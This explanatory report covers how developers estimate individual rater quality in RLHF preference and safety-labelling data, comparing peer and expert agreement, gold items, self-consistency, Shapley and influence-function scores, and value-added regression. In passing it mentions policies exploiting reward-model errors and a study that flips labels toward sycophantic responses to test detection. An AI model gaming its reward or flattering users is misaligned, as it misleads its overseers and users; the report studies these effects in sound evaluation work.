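# Estimating individual rater quality in preference data for AI training

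## Preference data and the people who produce it

Preference data are records of people's choices between outputs of an AI system. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train language models, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the choices are raters, and each thing they judge, usually a prompt with two responses, is an item. Some raters work for data vendors, some work on crowdsourcing sites, and some are users of a chatbot. They differ in how carefully they read, how much they know, how strict they are and what they like. To estimate a rater's quality, a developer has to separate the rater's effect on their record from the effect of the items they happened to get. The developer then has to decide which differences between raters count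 as good or bad work.

### From a comparison to a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, follows one comparison through the process. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater prefers the second answer.

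That choice helps to train a reward model, which is usually a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$$

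Here a and b are the two responses to the prompt x, d is the gap between their scores, and the fraction converts that gap into the probability that a rater picks a. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten points to every response's score changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

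The next step is to train the policy, the model that users will talk to. The policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward responses that score well. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that drifts too far can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the raters' choices. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so any incorrect assumptions the formula makes about raters also affect DPO.

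The formula does not record who made each choice. According to Liu and colleagues, the model implicitly assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, so each rater is an interchangeable draw from the same distribution. In *PEBS*, a paper on correcting for individual raters, Raj (2026) similarly criticizes the standard training objective for pooling everyone's choices and dropping the index that identifies each rater.

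Suppose the gap between two responses is 2, so that attentive raters with the usual taste pick the better one 88% of the time. The overall rate falls to 73% if 40% of the raters flip coins instead, or if nobody flips coins but 20% of the raters have exactly the opposite taste. Either way, the reward model learns a gap of about 1, and someone who sees only the pooled choices can't tell whether raters were careless or had different tastes.

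### Effort, skill, threshold and taste

For example, raters might have to label a chatbot's response "harmful" or "safe" when an adult has asked how to lower the risks of taking MDMA at a festival. The response is frank and mostly sound, but one of its tips is to drink as much water as possible. This is dangerous because MDMA makes the body retain water, and blood sodium can fall to a fatal level.

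One rater makes too little effort, skimming only the opening lines, which look sensible, before clicking "safe". Another reads every word but also clicks "safe" because they don't know about the sodium. This second rater lacks skill, which here includes both knowing the subject and understanding the task.

Two more raters both spot the bad tip and agree on how bad it is. They would rank a hundred such responses in the same order, from mildest to worst. But one calls a response harmful if it carries a real risk, while the other uses the word only for responses that would probably hurt most people who followed them. They differ in threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before a rater applies a label.

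Raters differ in taste when they disagree about what is good or bad. A rater who believes that frank advice about illegal drugs encourages their use would mark the response harmful even without the water tip. Another, who believes that refusing to answer puts festivalgoers in greater danger, might forgive the one flawed tip because of the rest of the advice.

Only effort and skill are clearly matters of quality. The skimmer and the uninformed rater are wrong by their own standards, because they would take back their labels if they read to the end or learned about the sodium. Further reading would not change the strict rater's mind or the lenient rater's, and neither has made a mistake if the instructions give no cutoff. A developer can settle their dispute by adding one, and a rater who then ignores it is doing poor work. Instructions can also overrule taste, but the developer then has to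 decide whose view the model will learn. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how the industry buys such data, that people outside the lab normally never see the instructions.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts disagreement over safety labels in a similar way. Operational failures, where raters misunderstand or botch the task, require training and quality control. A typical example is a rater who should judge only the model's response but reacts to the alarming prompt above it. Ambiguous policies require better wording, and differences of value require deliberation about whose perspectives to include. Operational failure covers effort and skill, while ambiguity and value differences correspond only loosely to threshold and taste. Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and value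 differences overlap, because clarifying a vague policy often means making a moral choice. Threshold and taste overlap in the same way, since a rater may be strict about drug advice because of a moral view about drugs.

A rater may also have no view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions on which they held no stable opinion. They also point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each of these raters can be perfectly consistent while measuring something different. Asking a better question may resolve what looks like a difference in taste between them.

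### Oversight data

Oversight data consists of judgments about whether an AI system's behavior is acceptable. It includes harm labels and labels for violations of a written policy. Developers use these judgments to train and evaluate models and the filters that screen model outputs.

A rater's threshold matters far more in oversight data than in pairwise choices. A strict rater who marks every response down by ten points still picks the same winner from a pair, because the gap between the two scores stays the same. But when the same rater has to label a single response "harmful" or "safe", those ten points can change the label.

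In *DisaBench* (2026), a test set for harms to disabled people, four raters scored prompts for harmfulness. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This pattern is hard to explain by some raters being better than others, although there were only four raters, and rankings of category averages can hide plenty of disagreement about single prompts. Raters agreed only weakly when they gave model responses a binary label, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A fifth rater then settled the 143 disputed cases and called 57 of them harmful, which raised the overall harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%. A stricter or more lenient fifth rater would have produced a different harm rate from the same responses.

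Raters' tastes also affect how they rate harm. *PluriHarms* (2026) is a set of 150 prompts, many deliberately contentious, with 15,000 ratings from 100 raters. The raters' traits, such as education and past experience of toxic content, helped to explain who disagreed with whom, often in combination with the prompt's topic, a pattern that random carelessness would not produce.

### What developers do with a rater's score

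Developers have good reason to want a quality score for each rater. Lambert describes a typical data contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer throws away much of the first batches. A developer can use rater scores in five main ways, whichever method produced them.

The mildest approach is to weight the labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote among raters the same as a 5-to-0 vote. Their method estimates each rater's reliability and gives a comparison less weight when reliable raters split over it. The weight never falls below one half, even when the split is even.

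Developers can also retrain raters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists retraining and filtering out poor data among the common responses to low quality. Retraining makes sense when raters lack skill. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examines 91 conversations in which the majority of human raters disagreed with the majority of a panel of language models about intent. The human raters had failed in two systematic ways, and better training would probably have reduced at least one. The paper objects to the cost of retraining, since the definitions change often and each change would mean retraining every group of raters.

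Pay is another way to influence rating quality. In an experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), workers on the crowdsourcing site Prolific could earn bonuses for their performance. Each worker judged nine items, including two gold items, whose answers were fixed in advance. Two is so few that a rater who flipped a coin for each would get both right a quarter of the time.

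Routing means sending particular items to particular raters. Liu and colleagues review methods that choose the comparison and the rater together to learn the most from a limited budget. This complicates scoring the same raters later, because if the best raters get the hardest items, their records will look worse than they should.

Finally, developers can dismiss a rater or delete the rater's labels. A bad score does the most damage here because a wrongly dismissed rater loses work and the data may lose a point of view, whereas a wrong weight distorts only some of the training signal. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Whether the new verdicts are better depends on why those raters were inconsistent.

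### PRISM

Studying individual raters requires data that show who gave which answer, and many public datasets leave this out. PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), is a major exception. The researchers recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Every rating has a stable pseudonymous identifier that links it to a survey of the participant's background and values.

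Participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues asked each of them for six conversations: two on anything, two on something that mattered to them personally, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, giving two replies at each later turn. This produced 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored replies, or between 45 and 50 replies per participant.

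The design suits its purpose of capturing different people's preferences on subjects where they disagree, but it is awkward for judging raters. Participants had no guidelines on what makes a reply good, so a low score may reflect only taste. Scores are also hard to compare between people, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, because two participants who like a reply equally may score it 60 and 80.

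A more serious problem is that participants chose their own items. Someone who asks about abortion sees different replies from someone who asks for a recipe, so a gap between their scores could come from the people or from the topics. The items diverge further after the opening turn, because the model whose reply a participant prefers there writes all the later replies. The dataset was not designed to have several raters judge the same item, though some near-overlap arose by accident. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of prompts asking whether God exists, from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Other datasets include overlap by design. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released 233,319 comparisons from raters in five countries, with at least ten raters on each of more than 2,500 sets of responses.

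### Teachers and pupils

Economists have worked on a similar problem in schools since the 1970s. Test scores differ from class to class, partly because of the teacher and partly because of the pupils. As Hanushek and Rivkin summarize it, value-added analysis defines a good teacher as one who consistently gets higher achievement from pupils, after allowing for influences such as family and earlier teachers. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) adjust each pupil's score for earlier scores and other characteristics, then average what is left over across a teacher's classes in other years to predict that teacher's impact. This is hard because, as Jackson, Rockoff and Staiger (2014) note, schools do not assign pupils to teachers at random. A teacher who is assigned promising pupils will look too good unless the adjustment captures what made them promising.

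Much of this carries over to preference data, with raters in place of teachers and items in place of pupils. The rater effect is the difference a given rater makes to some measured outcome, holding the items fixed. A value-added estimate is an estimate of that effect from a regression that adjusts for the items the rater received. Nonrandom assignment is again a problem whenever routing, skipping or free choice systematically gives some raters harder items than others. But someone other than the teacher can mark a pupil's test, whereas a rater's answers are themselves the product, and many items have no agreed answer to mark them against. Can a developer still estimate an individual rater's effect credibly enough to act on it? And would the estimate reflect effort and skill, or only threshold and taste?

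## Four ways to measure a rater's performance

Value-added estimates for teachers are based on test scores. To make similar estimates for raters, a developer first needs a measure to use in place of test scores. The developer can compare a rater's answers with other raters' answers, with an expert's, or with the same rater's earlier answers, or can try to measure how much the rater's answers improve the reward model. If the chosen measure rewards the wrong thing, such as copying the majority, a value-added estimate based on it will too.

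### Agreement with peers

Developers can measure peer agreement only on items that more than one rater judged. The simplest score is the fraction of items on which a rater gave the same answer as another rater, out of those both judged, averaged over all the other raters. This is cheap because the developer doesn't need an expert or a correct answer.

A rater can earn a high agreement score without reading the responses. If 90% of the responses in a batch are safe, someone who always clicks "safe" will agree with a perfectly accurate rater 90% of the time. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) builds on an existing fix called correlated agreement, which takes how often two raters' answers match on the same item and subtracts how often they match on different items. Both rates are 90% for the rater who always clicks "safe", so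 that rater scores zero.

Correlated agreement doesn't help when the peers share a mistake. If three of four raters don't know that drinking as much water as possible after taking MDMA is dangerous, the one who does know disagrees with the other three and gets the worst score. Raters with an unusual threshold or unusual tastes also lose points, however carefully they read. The score also depends on who the other raters are. A careful rater in a group of raters who choose at random will agree with them on half of pairwise choices, as often as they agree with each other.

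### Agreement with experts

Developers can instead ask an expert, such as a senior rater or a manager, to recheck a sample of each rater's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the workhorse of quality control in the industry, and uses a simple model of rater behavior to work out how many items the expert would have to check.

In the model, a rater treats each comparison carefully with probability η (eta) and otherwise flips a coin. A careful rater picks the first response with probability p, which is the share of the whole population that would prefer it. The expert picks the first response with probability p_e. The chance that the rater and the expert agree is then

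$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A rater who always chooses by coin flip has an η of 0 and agrees with the expert half the time. The number c determines how far above one half a careful rater's agreement rate can be. If everyone, including the expert, would pick the same response, c is 1 and a careful rater always agrees with the expert. If the population leans one way and the expert leans the other, c is negative. For a batch of items, the same formula holds with c replaced by its average.

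On close comparisons, c is tiny because it is calculated by multiplying two small numbers. If the population splits 60-40 and the expert also has a 60% chance of picking the more popular response, c is 4 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.04. A rater who is careful every time will agree with that expert on only 52% of such items.

The table below applies the formula to a rater who is always careful and one who is careful 80% of the time. The last column gives the approximate number of items the expert would have to check to tell the two raters apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

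| How the population and the expert split | c | Agreement, always careful | Agreement, careful 80% of the time | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-40 | 0.04 | 52.0% | 51.6% | 170,000 |
| 90-10 | 0.64 | 82.0% | 75.6% | 440 |
| 99-1 | 0.96 | 98.0% | 88.4% | 65 |

Real datasets mix close comparisons with clear ones, so Liu and colleagues ran a similar calculation on four of them. They derived a lower bound on the total error of any test, which adds the chance of passing a sloppy rater to the chance of failing a good one:

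$$\text{total error} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-nD}$$

Here n is the number of items checked, and D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how different the two raters' answers look per item. For PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, bringing this bound down to a reasonable level takes 100 to 500 checked items per rater. The fourth dataset, Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its comparisons have a clear winner.

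Even these numbers are optimistic, because the bound applies to an ideal checker who knows the true value of p for every item, whereas a real expert has only an opinion. The values of p are also estimates. They come from reward models for two of the datasets and from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback, not from polling people about each comparison.

Liu and colleagues imagine a rater who does 1,000 comparisons a week and gets a weekly review. If each review takes 100 to 500 checks, an expert would have to redo between a tenth and a half of the rater's work. A company that can afford this might as well hire experts to do the rating, but it would still need a way to assess them.

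More checking also can't separate c from η, because the agreement rate depends only on their product. Suppose a rater agrees with the expert 70% of the time, so that the product is 0.4. The rater may be careful every time on items where c is 0.4, or careful only 62.5% of the time on items where c is 0.64. The test that Liu and colleagues recommend assumes that the developer knows c. But c is lower for raters whose tastes differ from the expert's, so a developer who uses a single value for everyone will mistake unusual taste for carelessness. It is also lower for close comparisons, so a rater who happens to receive many of them will look careless unless the developer adjusts for difficulty.

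### Gold items

Gold items largely avoid these problems because the developer picks items with c close to 1. About 65 such items can replace 440 checks on ordinary 90-10 comparisons, as the bottom row of the table shows.

Finding golden questions is the hard part. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by largely the same research group, proposes using a reward model to select them. The model estimates the probability that people would prefer the first response, and the developer keeps the items whose estimates are furthest from 50%. On most of the six preference datasets tested, one such model matched the recorded preference over 90% of the time for the tenth of items whose estimates were furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove the remaining mistakes.

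The paper's other criterion is that gold items should look like ordinary ones. A rater who can spot the gold items may be careful only on those. The paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred gold items, partly because raters can game a small set.

The paper's experiment on Prolific compared gold items chosen this way with the attention checks common in surveys, which tell people which answer to click. Half of the 90 raters got each kind. Raters who answered both real gold items correctly were right on 92.2% of their other items, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The accuracy gap between raters who passed and those who failed was about 11 points with real gold items and 7 with attention checks, so the real gold items were better at separating good raters from bad ones.

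This evidence is encouraging but not very strong. Each rater judged only seven other items, so the 4-point advantage of real gold items amounts to less than a third of an item per rater. The researchers had also chosen those seven items because a reward model was confident about the answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well gold items predict performance on hard comparisons. The attention checks were also flawed. The task was to pick the safer response, but one check required raters to select a response full of ways to humiliate an ex on social media, which a conscientious rater might well have refused to do.

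Gold items rely on clear cases, which limits what they can measure. They are good at catching raters who don't read, and they catch some who don't know the subject. But a rater can pass every one and still be very bad at the subtle comparisons for which developers most need human judgment. Gold items also reveal little about how strict a rater is, because strict and lenient raters will both pass if every response is either obviously harmful or obviously fine. Using a reward model's confident predictions as gold items also risks circularity. If the model has learned to score long answers highly, it may score a long, wrong answer far above a better one, and raters who noticed the error would fail the resulting gold item.

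### Self-consistency

Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same answer to the same item shown twice. The developer repeats some items in the rater's queue and counts the matches. Liu and colleagues favor this method for preference data because it needs no expert and doesn't penalize unusual tastes. For example, a rater who disapproves of all frank advice about drugs and a rater who welcomes it can both score 100%.

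In their model, a careless rater flips a new coin each time and matches the earlier answer half the time. A careful rater usually gives the same answer again, but with probability δ (delta) the second answer is no better than a guess, so that careful raters contradict themselves with probability δ/2. Overall,

$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,(1 - \delta)}{2}$$

This is the formula for expert agreement with 1 − δ in place of c. Self-consistency therefore gives more information per item whenever 1 − δ is larger than the average c. If δ is 0.1, an always-careful rater matches their earlier answer 95% of the time, and one who is careful 80% of the time matches it 86% of the time. About 120 repeated items are enough to tell these two raters apart. In the model, it doesn't matter how close the comparisons are.

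Liu and colleagues found that self-consistency beat even the best-case bound for expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes. Its advantage was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many comparisons are close to 50-50. However, they simulated the repeat answers using assumed values of δ instead of having people label anything twice.

Whether δ is small depends on what a 60-40 split means. If 60% of people firmly prefer one response and 40% firmly prefer the other, everyone repeats their answer, δ is close to 0, and self-consistency works well. But it could be that each person is torn and would pick the first response six times out of ten. Two answers from the same careful person would then match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so δ would be 0.96 and self-consistency would be no better than asking an expert.

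Real comparisons presumably lie somewhere in between. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent raters in both PRISM and PluriHarms, so a developer should measure δ before relying on it. This is difficult because a developer can calculate only the product of η and 1 − δ from the match rate. A rater who repeats 90% of their answers may have thought carefully every time but found some choices difficult (δ = 0.2), or may have been careful only 80% of the time (δ = 0).

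Raters can also be consistent but bad at the task. The rater who doesn't know about water and MDMA will click "safe" both times, and so will the one who only skims the opening lines. Someone who always picks the longer response gets a perfect score. So does someone who always clicks on the left, unless the developer swaps the two responses when repeating the item. Raters may also remember what they clicked before, especially if the repeat comes soon after. A longer gap reduces this problem but gives raters more time to change their minds.

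Liu and colleagues also compare two ways for a developer to pay raters according to such a score. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to everyone above a cutoff, while pay under a linear contract rises steadily with the share of checks passed. They measure how far the developer's payoff under each contract falls short of what it would be if η were directly visible. With n checks, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the binary contract and to 1/n under the linear one, and no other contract improves on the linear rate. Ten times as many checks would thus cut the shortfall by a factor of ten under the linear contract, but by a little under four under the binary one. The binary contract does worse because raters have little reason to work harder once they are comfortably above the cutoff. More informative checks help under both contracts. These results assume that raters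 dislike risk. If raters cared only about their average pay, noise in the score would cost the developer nothing under a suitable linear contract.

### Raters who use language models

A rater who pastes items into a chatbot can pass all the checks described so far with almost no effort. A good chatbot will get clear gold items right, mostly repeat its answers, and agree with any peers who are also using it. On preference data, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels shared more information with a human rater's labels than two human experts' labels shared with each other. They also cite a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarizing task, when the models were much weaker than they are now.

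Zhang and colleagues look for information in a rater's answers that a language model could not have supplied. The developer has a model label the items, groups them by that label, and calculates correlated agreement separately within each group. Software that detects machine-written text doesn't work on these answers, because raters click them rather than write them.

For example, suppose the model called 100 responses "safe" and an honest peer called 10 of them harmful. A rater who copied the model would agree with the peer on 90% of items, but would also match the peer's answer to some other item in the group 90% of the time, and so would score zero. A second rater read the responses and called 10 of them harmful, including 6 of the peer's 10. This rater and the peer agree on 92 of the 100 items, but would agree on only 82 if their answers were unrelated. The second rater's score is the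 difference, 0.10, all of it from problems that both people noticed and the model missed.

Nobody knows who cheated in a real dataset, so Zhang and colleagues added simulated cheats to the real raters. Some copied GPT-4 on every item, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. The preference data contained 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four people. The researchers varied the mix of cheats and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat (0.5 is chance).

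Their method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.70 for ordinary correlated agreement and 0.65 for simple peer agreement. The Dawid-Skene model, which infers the true labels and each rater's error rates together, averaged 0.68. In the least favorable tenth of mixes, these three alternatives fell to 0.43 or lower, meaning they tended to rank honest raters below the cheats. On labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, their method beat correlated agreement by only 1 to 2 points.

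The method works best if the developer correctly guesses which model the cheats are using. When the two models differed, the cheats' answers often still correlated with honest raters' answers, so cheats could earn credit for work they hadn't done. The simulated cheats were also rather naive. A rater who forms an opinion first and then blends it with the chatbot's answer is much harder to catch, and Zhang and colleagues say that catching one may require many items with verified answers. All the models they tested are now old. If current models match human judgments more closely, there will be less purely human agreement left to detect.

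False accusations are a serious concern. Some real raters scored below the average cheat, possibly because they had difficult items or because they really were cheating. An honest rater who shares the model's opinions will also score near zero. A low score may justify a closer look at someone's work, but it doesn't prove that they used a chatbot.

A model can shape raters' answers even when they don't cheat. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) ran an experiment with 410 raters and openly showed some of them a language model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make the raters faster, but they made them more confident and pulled their labels strongly toward the model's. When language models were graded against these labels, their F1 score (a measure of accuracy) rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. Such suggestions would probably also raise peer agreement,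 even if nobody's judgment improved, because they pull raters toward the same answers.

### Effect on the trained reward model

The three kinds of agreement are all proxies for what the developer ultimately wants, a better model. The developer could try to measure this directly by estimating how much worse the reward model would be without a given rater.

The obvious approach is to leave one rater out. The developer trains the reward model once on everyone's data and once without one rater's data, then compares the two models on a test set. If V(D) is the performance of a model trained on the full dataset D, rater i's score is V(D) − V(D without i).

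Scoring raters by how much the reward model's performance drops when their data is removed can badly undervalue people whose work overlaps. For example, two raters might give identical answers to the same items, and a reward model trained on one or both sets of answers might get 70% of test items right, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing either rater leaves performance at 70%, so both score zero, even though removing both would reduce the model to guessing.

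The Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation, solves this problem. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, apply it to training data. It averages the improvement a rater makes when added to every possible group of other raters:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \text{ with } i) - V(S)\bigr]$$

Here n is the number of raters, S runs over every group that doesn't include rater i, and |S| is the size of S. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S come before rater i when all the raters join in random order. In the example, each rater adds 20 points if they come first and nothing if they come second, so each gets 10 points, and the two shares add up to the total improvement. When Ghorbani and Zou searched for mislabeled data in three datasets, they found the errors quickly in all three using Shapley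 values, while leaving out one data point at a time did little better than random inspection in two.

An exact calculation requires training a separate model for every possible group. Nine sources of preference data would take 511 training runs, and a hundred raters would take about 10³⁰. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) reduced the 511 runs to nine by training one model per source and adding up the changes that each source made to the probabilities of different responses. This shortcut is exact only under idealized training, but in their tests its errors were at most twice the variation from retraining the same model with a different random seed.

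That margin is tolerable for nine large sources but a big problem for individuals. A rater may contribute a few hundred comparisons out of a hundred thousand, and removing those could easily change the reward model less than a new random seed would. Pooling makes the problem worse because, as Liu and colleagues point out, developers mix each rater's labels with other people's and often with AI-generated data, then judge the finished model on dozens of metrics. The researchers consider it nearly impossible to assess a rater reliably from those results alone.

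Influence functions avoid the retraining. They estimate how the model's error on a chosen validation set would change if one training comparison counted slightly more:

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

In this formula, ∇ℓ(d) shows how the error on comparison d responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and ∇L_val shows the same for the validation set. H is the curvature of the training error, which determines how far the parameters would move. A positive value means giving the comparison more weight would make the model worse on the validation set.

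Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used this to look for biased labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses. In a second version, they flipped 4.17% to favor sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They trained a reward model on each version and calculated influence scores using validation sets in which the preferred responses were concise or free of flattery. The scores detected the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that scored each comparison.

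In the original labels, people who reviewed the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence scores judged 47 to be mislabeled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. So the method is useful for deciding which labels to recheck, though the other 53 comparisons it picked out were correct or ties.

The results depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues took theirs from a different dataset, the AUC in one test fell to 0.62. A validation set made up of concise answers will, by design, give bad scores to labels from people who like detail, so whoever chooses the set decides which tastes count as errors. Ghorbani and Zou found a similar problem when they valued medical data from 22 British health centers. Data from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, and they suspected the patients there were unusual. Age was the best predictor overall,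 but the Nottingham patients who developed the disease were not noticeably older than those who didn't. A rater with minority views could likewise get a negative score without making any mistakes.

Min and colleagues gave influence scores to individual comparisons rather than to people. The two raters in their study, an expert called Alice and a novice called Bob, are simulated. They see the same qualities in each response and differ only in how much they value correctness, coherence, complexity and brevity. The influence scores helped move Bob's priorities toward Alice's, which raised his agreement with her by 15.8%. Real novices also misjudge the qualities themselves, and they can't use an algorithm to adjust their priorities.

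A developer could still add up the influence scores of all the comparisons a real rater judged. The total would approximate the effect of leaving that rater out, but this is not quite the rater effect, because it removes the rater's items along with their labels. A mediocre rater who received rare and informative prompts could therefore look more valuable than an excellent one whose prompts resembled everybody else's. To isolate the effect of the labels, the developer would have to keep the items and replace only the labels with another rater's, which again requires overlap between raters.

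## Separating a rater's effect from the difficulty of the items

Whichever measure a developer chooses, a rater's average score depends partly on which items the rater received. For example, if raters A and B each judge 1,000 gold items, and most of A's are easy while most of B's are hard, A could score higher even if both raters are equally good.

| Rater | Share of hard items | Agreement with gold on easy items | Agreement with gold on hard items | Overall agreement |
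|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| B | 90% | 95% | 65% | 68% |

Rater B scores 5 points higher than rater A on each kind of item but 19 points lower overall, so a developer who dismissed the lower-scoring rater would lose the better one.

### The value-added regression

Economists adjust teachers' results for the pupils they taught. The equivalent regression for raters is

$$Y_{ri} = \alpha_r + \beta X_i + \varepsilon_{ri}$$

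Here Y_ri is the outcome when rater r judges item i, such as 1 for agreeing with the gold answer and 0 for disagreeing. The controls X_i are whatever the developer has recorded about the item, such as its topic, length or language, and β is their effect on the outcome. The rater effect is α_r. The noise term ε_ri contains everything else, including any difficulty the controls miss.

In the example, X_i is 1 for hard items and 0 for easy ones. Both raters score 30 points lower on hard items, so β is −30 points, and the regression estimates B's effect as 5 points higher than A's. This amounts to comparing the raters separately on easy and hard items, then averaging the two gaps. If each had received half easy and half hard items, A would have scored 75% and B 80%.

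The adjustment works only if, among items with the same controls, who receives an item is unrelated to its remaining difficulty. In symbols,

$$E[D_i \mid X_i,\ i \text{ goes to } r] = E[D_i \mid X_i] \quad \text{for every rater } r$$

where D_i is the difficulty of item i that the controls don't capture. This is much weaker than requiring random assignment. A router can send most of the hard items to B, as long as its choices among the hard items have nothing to do with how hard each one is.

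Suppose half of the hard items are also tricky, perhaps because the worse response sounds more confident. Every rater's accuracy is 20 percentage points lower on tricky items than on other hard ones. A gets 70% of the ordinary hard items right and 50% of the tricky ones, while B gets 75% and 55%. On an even mix of the two kinds, A would still score 60% and B 65%.

The router can recognize tricky items, but the developer's records label them only as "hard". If 90% of B's hard items are tricky and only 10% of A's are, A scores 68% on hard items and B scores 57%. B is still 5 points ahead on easy items. The regression averages B's 5-point lead and 11-point deficit, and so estimates that B is 3 points worse than A.

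The error on hard items is the effect of the hidden trait multiplied by the difference in how often each rater encounters it. Here that is −20 × (0.9 − 0.1), or −16 points, which turns B's true lead of 5 into a deficit of 11. Collecting more data narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove this bias, so even with a million items per rater, the regression would still put B 3 points behind. The same error occurs without a router if A can see which items are tricky and skips them.

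### How items reach raters

Developers have good reasons to assign items nonrandomly. In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) had raters mark the participants, treatments and outcomes in summaries of clinical trials. They trained a model to predict which sentences lay raters would get wrong, then gave medical experts the summaries with the highest predicted difficulty and a similar number chosen at random. Adding expert labels for the difficult summaries produced a better system than adding them for the random ones. But when experts get harder items, comparing them with lay raters on all their work mixes differences in skill with differences in item difficulty.

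Predicted difficulty is a weak control for an item's actual difficulty. In this study it correlated with measured difficulty at between 0.55 and 0.62, so it explained at most 39% of the variation. Agreement among raters isn't a good substitute, because it correlated with difficulty at only about 0.3.

A weak prediction can be enough if a software router assigns every item using only the predicted score. Two items with the same score are then equally likely to go to a given rater, even if one is much harder, so controlling for the score satisfies the condition. The developer needs to record the information the router used, which is easier than measuring difficulty. Both raters must also receive items at some of the same scores. If all items above 0.7 go to experts and all items below it go to lay raters, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how lay raters would have done above the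 cutoff.

The same problem arises when separate pools of raters label different items. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. Science items went to people with relevant degrees, code to people who had worked as software engineers, and other languages to fluent speakers. The vendor Translated managed the multilingual raters, and Scale AI managed the rest. The multilingual raters more often called a response only "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced more similar responses. Because the two vendors' raters worked on different items, the labels alone can't show which explanation is right.

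When raters can skip prompts, they choose which items they rate. Android Authority reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that evaluates responses from Google's Gemini, had told raters to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or math, but later told them not to skip these and to rate the parts they understood. A rater who knew no math could have had an excellent record under the old rule and a mediocre one under the new rule with no change in ability. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024) includes Google's reply that these ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help measure how well its systems work.

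Other routes are less visible:

- **Time of day.** If raters can pass over items in a shared queue, people on the late shift may get the leftovers.
- **Escalation.** Senior raters often see only cases that others couldn't settle, as the fifth rater in DisaBench did.
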